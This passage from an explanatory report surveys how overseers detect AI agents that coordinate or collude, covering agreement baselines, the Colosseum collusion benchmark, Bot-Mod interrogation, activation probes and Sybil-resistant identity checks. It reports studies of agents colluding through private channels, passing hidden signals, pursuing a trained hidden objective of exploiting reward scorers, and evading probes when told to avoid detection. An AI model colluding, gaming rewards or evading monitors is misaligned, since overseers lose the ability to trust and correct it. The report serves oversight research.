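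Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair comparison has to subtract that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from this measure:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two unrelated models are each right 90 percent of the time, both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they should agree on 82 percent. A pair with the same accuracy that agreed on 91 percent would score 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for a model's confidence. They also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, today's agents may resemble one another more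 than the models in these studies did.

For longer texts, the value of similarity as evidence depends heavily on what the texts are compared with. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For reference, the similarity between responses to unrelated requests was 0.1 to 0.2.

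Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two relevant answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as one that likened time to a river and another to a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra resemblance remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

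Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that their reference is not a matched baseline. Neither they nor Schaeffer and colleagues have a human baseline. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Contact can make agents more alike even if nobody organises them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game with groups of 24 agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent could see its own last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a larger group.

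With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on the same letter within about 15 rounds, each made up of many such games across the group. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Agents nearly always kept their letter after matching a partner and nearly always switched after failing to match, so a letter that was slightly ahead soon spread. Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them.

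The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. Once there were enough of them, all the other agents adopted that letter too. A few accounts under one operator could change a convention this way, and the honest majority would then behave the same way as those accounts. An overseer who looked only at the final behaviour could not tell who had started the change. The order in which agents switched would be more informative.

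### What a coordination test has to compare

Most null models for human networks assume that unconnected accounts choose independently. Silva and colleagues' null model, for example, does not account for shared interests, so agents that run on the same AI model and all prefer the same posts would look coordinated.

A null model for agents has to reproduce the innocent reasons for similarity. An overseer could build one by running test agents, isolated from one another, with the same model and prompt template (the standard instructions that many operators copy) as the suspects. The test agents would see the same feed on the same schedule, with the suspects' own posts removed. Their rate of agreement would estimate how often the suspects would agree without any contact.

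Suppose two accounts each face the same 20 open choices, such as which city to recommend, and agree on 13. The first three rows below use the average agreement rates from Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. The last row assumes a rate of 75 percent for agents that also share a template and a feed. The calculation treats the 20 choices as independent and equally likely to match.

| Unconnected pair used for comparison | Rate of agreement | Expected matches | Chance of 8 or more | Chance of 13 or more |
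|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 2.8 | 0.4% | About 1 in 4 million |
| Agents on different models | 36% | 7.2 | 44% | 0.8% |
| Agents on the same model | 58% | 11.6 | 97% | 35% |
| Same model, template and feed | 75% (assumed) | 15 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Thirteen matches would be overwhelming evidence of a link between two people, but they are unremarkable for two agents on the same model. If the agents also share a template and feed, 13 is slightly fewer than expected. Unconnected people rarely reach eight matches, but an overseer who kept that threshold for agents would flag 97 percent of unconnected pairs on the same model.

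A stricter threshold helps, but large networks contain many pairs of agents. A network of 1,000 unconnected agents on one model has 499,500 pairs. With an agreement rate of 58 percent, about 1,070 of those pairs would match on at least 18 choices by chance. The overseer would need to compare more choices per account or use other evidence, such as private credentials.

An overseer often does not know which model or instructions an agent uses. A cautious overseer can test several likely combinations and use the highest rate of agreement among them as the baseline. This makes false accusations less likely but misses more real groups. Some coordination may still stand out. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that treating copies of a model as independent predicted coordination well in small groups, but that most larger groups coordinated more than predicted and groups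 that mixed two models matched less.

The first version of Murtuza's analysis of the wiki edits would have produced a highly significant result on almost any data. It took pairs of edits to the same page within a day of each other and tested whether more of them came from two different agents than chance would explain. To estimate chance, it shuffled the agents' names among the edits. But the program had already discarded every pair by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and no shuffle could exceed that number. The resulting p-value was about 0.0005.

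The corrected test kept all pairs except those from the least active agents and a few very busy pages. Of the 27,162 pairs, 88.6 percent came from different agents, a smaller share than chance would produce. The main pattern was single agents making several edits in a row. Including eight of the busy pages would have raised the number of pairs to 556,513.

Agents on the wiki were nevertheless communicating. The vocabulary they used to pass on information appeared in 31.6 percent of edits. The timing test missed this because it measured only whether different agents edited close together in time, and long editing sessions by single agents outweighed the exchanges between them.

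### When cooperation is the purpose

Even a perfect test for coordination may not show whether agents are misbehaving, because companies often deploy agents to cooperate. A team that divides up work and shares its results should look coordinated. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines collusion by its effect. A subset of agents colludes if it steers the group away from its intended goal and the group's result is worse by at least a chosen amount than it would otherwise have been.

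Suppose six agents assign patients to hospitals and normally score 100 points for short journeys and suitable care. Two of them start favouring their own hospital, and the score falls to 85. The measure of collusion is that 15-point loss, whether or not the two agents' messages look alike. If they exchanged hundreds of messages and the score stayed at 100, the measure would show no collusion.

When Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it, most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. In other tests, the agents' messages contained plans to collude, but their actions were often harmless. A monitor would have raised false alarms if it checked only the messages and missed the plans if it checked only the actions.

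Messages can also be hard to judge. A manager might have welcomed one message that the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion, in which an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests to another agent that they avoid duplicating work.

Judging agents by their effects also has limits. An agent may score poorly because it is incompetent, or score well while harming outsiders. For example, sellers' agents that agree to keep prices high may serve their operators very well at customers' expense. An overseer therefore also has to ask what each agent had permission to do and whose permission it needed. Two agents from one company may be free to share a customer list, but the same exchange between rival companies could be a serious breach.

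This approach suits a work team, which has a stated goal and an operator who can say what is allowed. On an open forum, thousands of operators have different goals, and there is no normal score against which to measure a loss. The forum's rules can still forbid particular acts, such as fraud or voting with several accounts under false names. An overseer can use similarity between accounts to decide which to examine first, but not to prove that any of them broke a rule.

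## Can an overseer question agents or read their internal states?

An overseer who has picked out a suspicious agent still has to find out what it is trying to do. The overseer can question the agent or inspect the numbers its language model computes as it writes, two methods that hardly existed for human accounts.

Platforms could write to their users, but replies took hours or days, staff had to read them, and the owner of a fake account could lie or abandon it. An agent usually answers within seconds, and another program can assess the answer, so an overseer can question thousands of agents. No platform could observe a user's thoughts, but a language model's calculations take place on a computer, where whoever runs the model can record them.

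### Why not simply ask?

The most direct approach is to ask an agent whether it has a hidden aim. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions of this kind to two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta. One was the ordinary version, and researchers had trained the other to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training.

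The ordinary version gave false confessions on 4 of the 22 questions, agreeing, for example, that it had a hidden objective. Denials are also unreliable, because a model that acquired a secret objective in training may be unable to report it. An overseer who relied on direct questions would therefore accuse some honest agents and clear some harmful ones.

### How Bot-Mod questions an agent

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct method called Bot-Mod. Bot-Mod questions an agent about one of its posts, then estimates which of five intents best explains the answers. One is honest participation. The other four, which count as malicious, are promoting a product while appearing neutral, pushing a political or ideological position while appearing even-handed, coaxing others into revealing secrets such as passwords, and spamming.

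A second language model, the moderator, assesses the agent. It sees the post and the answers, but not the agent's instructions or internal states. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Starting estimate.** The moderator reads the post and names the most likely intent. Bot-Mod records the probability that the model gave to each of the five labels, not just its choice. It then makes these probabilities less extreme, because language models tend to be overconfident. If there were only two labels, 90 and 10 percent would become 57 and 43 percent. Every intent also keeps a probability of at least 2 percent.
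2. **Questions.** Bot-Mod asks up to three questions, using techniques from research on interviewing suspects. One asks how the agent went about its work, such as how it chose where to post. Another asks for details that someone could check, such as the links it has shared. The last is a confident claim that the agent is serving some outside goal, which the agent is invited to correct. Each question has four wordings, and Bot-Mod picks one at random so that agents cannot prepare for it.
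3. **Likelihood.** In five separate sessions, the moderator plays an agent with each of the five intents. Bot-Mod measures how probable the real agent's answer would be in each session, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. It then subtracts the average for typical answers to that type of question, since some intents make almost any answer look more probable.
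4. **Updating.** Bot-Mod multiplies the probability of each intent by a number that depends on how well the intent explains the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.
5. **Stopping.** Questioning ends once the probability that the agent is honest, or the combined probability of the four malicious intents, reaches 98 percent. Otherwise it ends after the third question. Bot-Mod flags the agent if the malicious intents together have a probability of at least 50 percent.

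The updating step uses this formula, where the sign ∝ means "proportional to":

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(15.4 × (score − typical score))

This is Bayes' rule with the evidence deliberately weakened. Suppose that an agent's answer fits a hidden promoter slightly better than a typical answer does, and fits an honest participant slightly worse. The scores here are invented:

| Intent | Before | Score minus typical score | Multiplier | Product | After |
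|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest participation | 50% | −0.05 | 0.46 | 0.232 | 22.8% |
| Hidden promotion | 20% | +0.06 | 2.52 | 0.504 | 49.5% |
| Pushing a position | 15% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 14.7% |
| Coaxing out secrets | 10% | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 7.2% |
| Spam | 5% | +0.01 | 1.17 | 0.058 | 5.7% |

The products add up to 1.017, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The combined probability of the malicious intents has risen from 50 to 77 percent, still below 98 percent, so Bot-Mod asks another question. If the question just answered had been the third, Bot-Mod would have flagged the agent as a hidden promoter.

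The researchers fitted the factor of 15.4 on training examples. It makes every answer count as if it were about 15 tokens long. Without it, small differences in style would produce near-certainty. In the example, the answer favours hidden promotion over honest participation by 0.11 per token. Over a 200-token answer, the longest allowed, the full evidence would multiply the odds of hidden promotion by about 3.6 billion, whereas Bot-Mod multiplies them by 5.4.

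### How well did questioning work?

Nobody has a list of Moltbook agents whose secret aims are known, so Al-Lawati and colleagues created their own agents. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote instructions for honest and malicious agents suited to particular Moltbook communities. Three small models then followed these instructions to write new posts and reply to real Moltbook posts. The researchers tested Bot-Mod on seven communities they had also used to set its parameters, and on six new ones, including forums for politics and philosophy.

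The main measure is a composite F1 score that gives 70 percent of the weight to telling malicious agents from honest ones and 30 percent to correctly identifying the malicious intent.

| Method | Recall, familiar | False positive rate, familiar | Composite F1, familiar | Recall, new | False positive rate, new | Composite F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads only the post | 49.8% | 5.5% | 0.601 | 53.8% | 9.2% | 0.600 |
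| AgentXposed | 47.3% | 23.9% | 0.500 | 47.7% | 25.4% | 0.492 |
| A model reads the post and the answers to Bot-Mod's questions | 63.9% | 14.0% | 0.655 | 69.9% | 15.4% | 0.661 |
| Bot-Mod | 67.2% | 9.1% | 0.736 | 58.3% | 7.0% | 0.684 |

Questioning raised Bot-Mod's composite F1 above that of its starting estimate by 0.126 in familiar communities and 0.08 in new ones. The answers helped most with comments, which are shorter than posts and provide less evidence on their own.

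The results also depended on how the answers were assessed. A model that simply read the answers found more of the malicious agents in new communities than Bot-Mod did, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many honest ones. It was also easier to fool. When the researchers instructed malicious agents to act harmlessly under questioning, its recall fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, while Bot-Mod's rose by 3 to 4. The researchers' explanation for the rise is that an agent that suddenly protests its innocence does not sound like an ordinary participant.

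*Who's the Mole?* (2025) introduced AgentXposed for teams of agents. It also questions suspects, using an adaptation of the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. Before questioning, it builds a personality profile of each agent and then watches the team's conversations for anomalies. In the comparison with Bot-Mod, it flagged agents whose personality scores shifted during questioning, including about a quarter of the honest ones. The comparison left out AgentXposed's monitoring of conversations over time, so the results may understate how well it works in a team.

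Leaving out the request for checkable details made almost no difference to Bot-Mod's results, perhaps because it scores how probable an answer is but never looks up the links. A platform could catch false answers by checking them against its records of what each agent posted, so asking for these details may be more useful in practice than in this test.

### How many flagged agents would be harmful?

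In the test, more than 40 percent of the agents were malicious, and 85 percent of Bot-Mod's flags were correct. Its precision would be much lower on a network where 5 percent of agents are malicious. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag 336 of the 500 malicious ones and about 860 of the 9,500 honest ones, so only about 28 percent of its flags would be correct. With the error rates from new communities, precision would be about 30 percent.

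Bot-Mod is therefore a poor basis for banning agents picked at random, but it could help with agents that other evidence has already made suspicious. If half of the agents referred to it were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, about 88 percent of its flags would be correct. An overseer could also treat its more confident verdicts differently, since 93 percent were correct in cases that reached the 98 percent threshold, compared with 73 to 77 percent in the rest. Only about a fifth of cases reached that threshold.

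Bot-Mod's low false positive rate depends on which model acts as moderator. The main results used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. With Mistral 7B as moderator, composite F1 was slightly higher, at 0.738 and 0.712, but Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 35 percent of honest agents in familiar communities and 40 percent in new ones. An overseer who chose between the two by F1 alone would pick Mistral, which does far more damage when harmful agents are rare.

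The test also favoured Bot-Mod in some ways. The moderator considers the same five intents that the researchers gave the agents, so the right answer was always on the list. Bot-Mod would assign an agent with any other aim to whichever listed intent fits best. It also cannot account for agents that have harmless instructions but cause harm by accident.

Bot-Mod did do well on a different set of simulated conversations, in which agents posed as recruiters or journalists on LinkedIn to get private information. It told malicious agents from honest ones with an F1 of 0.867, without any adjustment. But these agents were played by the same small models, each with only seven or eight billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Al-Lawati and colleagues leave more capable agents, and agents whose aims come from training, to future work.

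### What messages and actions leave out

Questioning depends on what an agent writes, which may be a poor guide to what it does. In their Colosseum tests, Nakamura and colleagues studied a pair of agents with a private channel. They had a language model rate how collusive the messages were, from 0 to 5, and compared the ratings with how much the pair gained relative to the other agents.

When nobody told the pair to collude, the private channel improved the pair's position for 11 of the 19 models tested, but the rating rose by a point or more for only two. Eleven is weak evidence of collusion, since about half of the models would improve by chance if the channel made no difference. When the researchers told the pairs to maximise their own gains, both measures rose for 15 models. Even then, the models with the most suspicious messages did not gain the most.

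The experiments also suggest that an overseer who cannot examine every agent closely could start with those that control something the others need. In a simulated hospital system, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their secret aims, while groups of ordinary department agents often failed.

### How probes read internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small program that combines these numbers into a single score. Researchers train it on two sets of examples, and it learns how much weight to give each number so that one set scores high and the other low.

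*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train a probe for deception. Researchers instruct a model to be honest or dishonest, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They cut off the end of the statement so the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to groups of agents. Its benchmark, NARCBench, begins with 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and vote. Each scenario runs twice, once with honest agents and once with two agents that have a private channel and instructions to steer the vote secretly.

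A probe scores each agent, and a formula combines the scores. One formula takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the first gives 2.4 and the second gives 2.2 − 0.2, or 2.0. The second works well only if the overseer knows that two agents are colluding.

On committee scenarios from subject areas left out of training, AUROC was 1.00 for all four models tested. The researchers then applied the same probes to other tasks:

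- **Blackjack.** One agent passed hidden signals to another in ordinary table talk. The best formula for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts after seeing examples of collusion from the committee task, caught 11 of 20 colluding games.
- **Six other group tasks,** such as approving bad code or slanting a news story. AUROC was well above chance, but with a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best formula caught only 38 percent of the colluding groups.
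- **Collusion without instructions.** Pairs of agents had to review each other's work but could not send enough of it to check properly, and some approved it anyway. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. The researchers could not tell whether these agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

The blackjack result is less precise than it looks because there were only 20 honest games. A single false alarm would have made the false positive rate 5 percent.

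### Detecting collusion by its effects

A probe trained on examples of collusion may miss kinds that are not in its training data. For *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a monitor only on innocent exchanges. They simulated auctions in which agents could pass their internal states directly to one another, leaving no text for an overseer to read. Some agents formed a cartel to keep bids low.

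The monitor runs three checks in order. The first measures how unusual the private message is compared with innocent ones. The second compares the receiver's likely bids with those it would make if the message were blocked or replaced and everything else stayed the same. If the receiver would bid 112 credits on average without the message and 103 with it, the 9-credit drop counts towards an alarm. The third looks for internal features that rarely or never appear in innocent exchanges.

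AUROC averaged 0.993 when both agents ran on the same family of models, and 0.854 when they did not. In a larger test with 100 bidders, the second check alone had an AUROC of 1.00, while the other two had 0.667 each. The monitor thus depends on the overseer's ability to rerun a decision without the suspicious message. That is easy in a simulation, but on a live network the overseer would need control of the agent's model and a record of everything else the agent had seen.

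This approach resembles Colosseum's because both judge agents by what changes when they communicate. It has not been tested on agents that develop a private code themselves. Kaur and colleagues prepared the coded message in advance and told the receiving agent to work out its strategic meaning.

### Did the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) points out a flaw in earlier tests of collusion probes. Every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it could not tell whether the agent had acted on it.

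One benchmark tests whether a monitor can flag agents that collude without also flagging agents that are told to collude but refuse. Groups of three to eight agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. In some groups, a few agents are told to secretly steer the others towards the worse option. In other groups, a few agents get the same instruction with a note that they have decided to refuse, and they then decline in the private channel.

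A probe trained with NARCBench's published method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Another published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. The researchers' reconstruction of it flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers, but only 19 percent of agents given no special instruction.

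Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe of their own and included refusers among the innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' instructions contained an extra note, which the probe could have learned to detect. So the researchers reran the model on the same public messages without the instructions and private messages, and AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeat tests with two other models and a second task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

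Part of this drop may be because the probe was never trained on text with the instructions missing. Another test avoids that problem by using groups in which agents were told to collude but made no private deal and did not vote for the worse option. The probe still flagged 59 percent of these groups, compared with 90 percent of those that acted on the instruction.

The researchers recommend several checks for any collusion monitor:

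| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Score groups before the vote | A rule that only looked for votes for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and found nothing before it |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | The published type of probe had an AUROC of 0.46 |
| Remove the instruction from the text | The best probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 |
| Try a classifier without access to the model | Message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size gave an AUROC of 0.883 against uninstructed agents, but 0.542 against refusers |
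| Estimate how much the public discussion reveals | In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote |

Bot researchers had made the same kind of mistake. Hays and colleagues found that a word such as "earthquake" was enough to guess the labels in one dataset. In both cases the labels were correct, but they coincided with something easier to detect.

A formula in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows when this happens to probes for lying. Suppose that half of the examples have an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, and that the model lies in a share h of the first half and a share d of the second. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" then agree in this share of cases:

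((1 − h) + d) / 2

If the model always obeys, h is 0 and d is 1, so the labels always agree and no test on those examples can show which label the probe has learned. If the model lies in 60 percent of cases when instructed to deceive and never otherwise, the labels agree 80 percent of the time, and researchers can check the probe on the 20 percent where they differ.

### Can a probe detect a decision?

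Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain anything about an agent's own choice. They instructed agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to comply. Some joined and some refused. Because both groups had the same instruction, a probe trained to tell them apart could not rely on the instruction.

This probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from refusers in the original groups, and its AUROC was still 0.73 when the researchers removed the instructions. These results suggest that an overseer can partly read an agent's decision from its internal states. But the probe's worst false alarms were on honest agents that coordinated through a private channel for innocent reasons, so it may mainly detect that an agent has agreed to something in private.

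The probe is not yet a reliable alarm. Its best version caught 45 percent of collusion attempts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and adding more examples of joiners did not help. If 5 percent of groups were colluding, about 70 percent of its alarms would be right, compared with 28 percent for Bot-Mod, because its false positives are rarer. But its false positive rate may not hold elsewhere. When the researchers moved their other probe between two tasks without resetting its threshold, that probe's false positive rate rose from 1 percent to as much as 4 percent. With the same rise here, only about 37 percent of alarms would be right.

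The researchers also tested agents whose collusive goal came from training instead of an instruction. They trained copies of a model on colluders' replies with the instructions removed. In a pilot, these agents voted for the worse option 96 percent of the time, while the original model and a copy trained on honest replies never did. Both probes distinguished the collusive agents from the honest ones, with AUROCs of about 0.99 and 0.93.

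Neither probe worked well as an alarm at its existing threshold, though. The probe that mostly detected instructions flagged every group with collusive agents, but also 21 to 28 percent of the honest groups. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the collusive groups. The experiment used just ten scenarios, and the probes may have responded to some other feature of the colluders' replies in training rather than to a goal.

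Agents may also behave differently if they know about the monitor. In a further test, the first probe's recall fell from 87 to 71 percent when all agents were told about the monitor, and to 55 percent when colluders were also told to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. A harder test would use agents trained to defeat the probe, which these were not.

### Who can read activations?

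Only whoever runs a model can record its activations. For most agents that is the model provider, and for agents using a downloaded model it is the operator. A forum such as Moltbook receives only the text that agents send, so it can question them but cannot read their internal states. Kaur and colleagues expect platforms to have full access to agents they host, but only to be able to prompt agents hosted elsewhere.

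Anyone who can record an agent's activations can usually read its instructions too. This limits the value of a probe that mainly detects an instruction to collude, since the overseer could look for the instruction itself. Such a probe could still help if privacy rules kept the overseer from reading the text, or if the goal of colluding came from training rather than from an instruction.

Groups are harder to check when their agents come from several model providers. The formulas that combine scores need a score from every agent, so no single provider could calculate the result unless the others shared their scores. The providers would also have to make the scores comparable, because each model needs its own probe.

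An overseer without access to an agent's internal states can run a record of its behaviour through a different model and read that model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this by running records from Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of cases at a false positive rate of 2 percent and only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. These rates are per turn, so at 1 percent an honest agent would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns, if the errors were independent.

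The activations in this method belong to the second model, so they can reflect only what the record contains. If a decision by the original agent left no trace in its words or actions, the second model cannot recover it.

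## Can registration and identity checks do what detection cannot?

Even if an overseer could read an agent's intentions, it would not learn from them who runs the agent or how many other agents that person runs. Detectors try to infer this from behaviour. A platform could instead require evidence of identity before it lets an agent join.

### Why one operator can pose as many

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why such evidence is hard to get. The paper covers networks of computers that store or process data for one another. Their designers guard against a hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers, which helps only if those computers really are separate. But a distant computer appears only as an identity, such as a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate thousands of keys. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

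If no trusted authority certifies identities, members have to test newcomers themselves or rely on other members to vouch for them. A test might be a puzzle that takes computing power to solve. The newcomer receives a random number and has to combine it with other numbers until a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input, gives a result that ends in a set number of binary zeros. Only trial and error works, and each extra zero doubles the expected effort, but checking an answer takes one calculation.

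The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve, so an operator with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 newcomers. If newcomers can solve it at different times, the operator can create an unlimited number of identities by reusing the same computer for each one.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a network accepts anyone whom ten members have tested and vouched for. An operator who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an operator with one ordinary computer can approach 1,000 honest members in 100 groups of ten, present a different identity to each group, and get all 100 accepted.

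Douceur concludes that large networks need a central authority, though it may be implicit. A system that identifies computers by their network addresses, for example, relies on whoever allocates the addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur does not explain how an authority should make sure nobody gets two identities. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

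Moltbook's puzzle for keeping humans out does nothing to limit Sybil accounts. A correct answer shows that the solver had access to a language model, and one model can solve the puzzle for every account an operator has.

### How SybilRank uses friendships

On a human social network, friendships provide further evidence. An operator can create thousands of accounts quickly, but persuading thousands of real people to befriend them takes longer. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), used this difference to design SybilRank, a system for networks on which friendship is mutual. It works as follows:

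1. Staff check a few accounts by hand, spread across the network's communities, and divide a fixed amount of "trust" equally among those that pass. At Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, about 100 checks were enough for 11 million users.
2. In each round, every account gives away all its trust in equal shares to its friends, and receives shares from them in return.
3. The program stops after a small number of rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts.
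4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts have no advantage.
5. Staff inspect the accounts with the lowest scores first.

In the invented network below, A, B, C and D are real people who are all friends with one another. X, Y and Z are fake accounts that are also all friends with one another. The only link between the two groups is a friendship between D and X. Staff have checked A and B and given each 360 units of trust.

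| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score (trust per friend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 360 | 120 | 180 | 147 | 49 |
| B | 3 | 360 | 120 | 180 | 147 | 49 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 240 | 140 | 160 | 53 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 240 | 160 | 187 | 47 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Trust reaches the fakes only through D, so after three rounds they have much lower scores than the real accounts. The rounds have to stop early because, if they continued indefinitely, trust would spread until every account had a score of 36.

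Nearly all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest at Tuenti were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5 percent of the accounts that users had reported were fake, so SybilRank let Tuenti's staff find 18 times as many fakes in the same time.

The method fails if fake accounts befriend many real ones. If B also befriended Z, and C befriended Y, Z would score 32 after three rounds and B only 28, even though staff had checked B. In a simulation with 5,000 fakes and 10,000 real Facebook accounts, AUROC fell to about 0.70 once there were 1,500 links between the two groups.

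Boshmaf and colleagues argue in *Íntegro* (2015) that attackers can easily befriend many real users. Their system therefore predicts which users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts, and lets less trust pass through those users' links. In an extended version of the paper, Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020) introduced SybilEdge, which detects new fake accounts based on whom they try to befriend and how those users respond. On Facebook, its AUROC was above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests.

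### Do links between agents carry the same information?

These methods work because many people are choosy about their friends. An agent may accept every friend request, especially if its instructions encourage it to be sociable. Moltbook, for example, instructed agents to "be the friend who shows up". A fraudster's agents could therefore collect links to honest agents with almost no effort.

SybilRank would also work poorly on Moltbook because honest agents have too few mutual links to pass trust along. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 cases in which one agent interacted with another, and only 3.3 percent were mutual. An older study found that 22 percent of follower relationships on Twitter were mutual. The 18,855 mutual pairs on Moltbook can include at most 37,710 agents, less than a third of the roughly 120,000 that had posted. Trust could never reach the others, so SybilRank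 would rank most honest agents as low as fakes.

SybilRank might work better with links that are harder to get than friendships. On a market, it could use completed trades. A fraudster's agents could trade with one another many times without raising their scores much, because trust would reach them only through trades with outsiders.

### Who owned the agents on Moltbook?

Moltbook tried to connect each agent to a person. Anyone could register an agent with a single request, without logging in. A person then claimed the agent by confirming an email address and posting on X. The data that Mukherjee and colleagues collected also include unclaimed agents.

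The often-quoted average of 88 agents per person comes from Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz's researchers found that the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the site's entire database. The database held 1.5 million registered agents and a separate list of just over 17,000 owners.

The average of 88 agents per owner may not be typical. Wiz found no limit on how quickly anyone could register agents, and Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli said he had told his agent to register a million. If those were among the 1.5 million, the remaining agents would average about 29 per owner, and many of those may have had no owner. The two totals therefore do not fully support Wiz's statement that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

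Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had more than one, and inferred that Moltbook had no bot farms. This is almost the opposite of Wiz's conclusion, but the two findings are compatible because Wiz counted every registration, while Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 108,490 profiles, nearly all of them claimed.

But one operator could create fifty X accounts, claim one agent with each, and appear to be fifty people. Of the linked accounts, 71.1 percent had the default picture and no description, and more than half had no followers. Accounts created this way might look like that, but so might the account of someone who joined X just to claim one agent, so we cannot tell from the data how often one operator used many accounts. In an earlier sample of 18,651 owners' accounts, Li found that only 30.9 percent had no followers. Either later owners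 had emptier accounts or one of the datasets recorded missing information as zero.

Some of the links lead to real people. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) used them to find agents' owners, 11 of whom gave interviews. But the links also go out of date. When the researchers checked 1,494 of the X accounts in August 2026, 213 had been suspended, renamed or deleted.

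The database also contained every agent's secret key, so anyone who found the fault could post as any agent on the site until Moltbook fixed it. About 35,000 email addresses were exposed too. The more information a platform collects to identify operators, the more a leak can expose.

### What the proposed credentials establish

Researchers and companies have proposed several stronger checks. They establish different things, and most are still at an early stage for agents:

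| Proposal | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost in privacy and openness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The same key holder has returned | Who runs the agent, and how many others they run | Makes an agent's activity easier to track | Many separate schemes |
| Signed delegation | An operator authorised the agent to do certain things | Whether the agent is doing what the operator wanted | May reveal the operator to everyone the agent deals with | General standards exist; work on agents is under way |
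| Personhood credential | A distinct person is behind the agent | Whether that person is honest or has lent out the credential | Excludes people who cannot or will not pass the check | In use for people, unsettled for agents |
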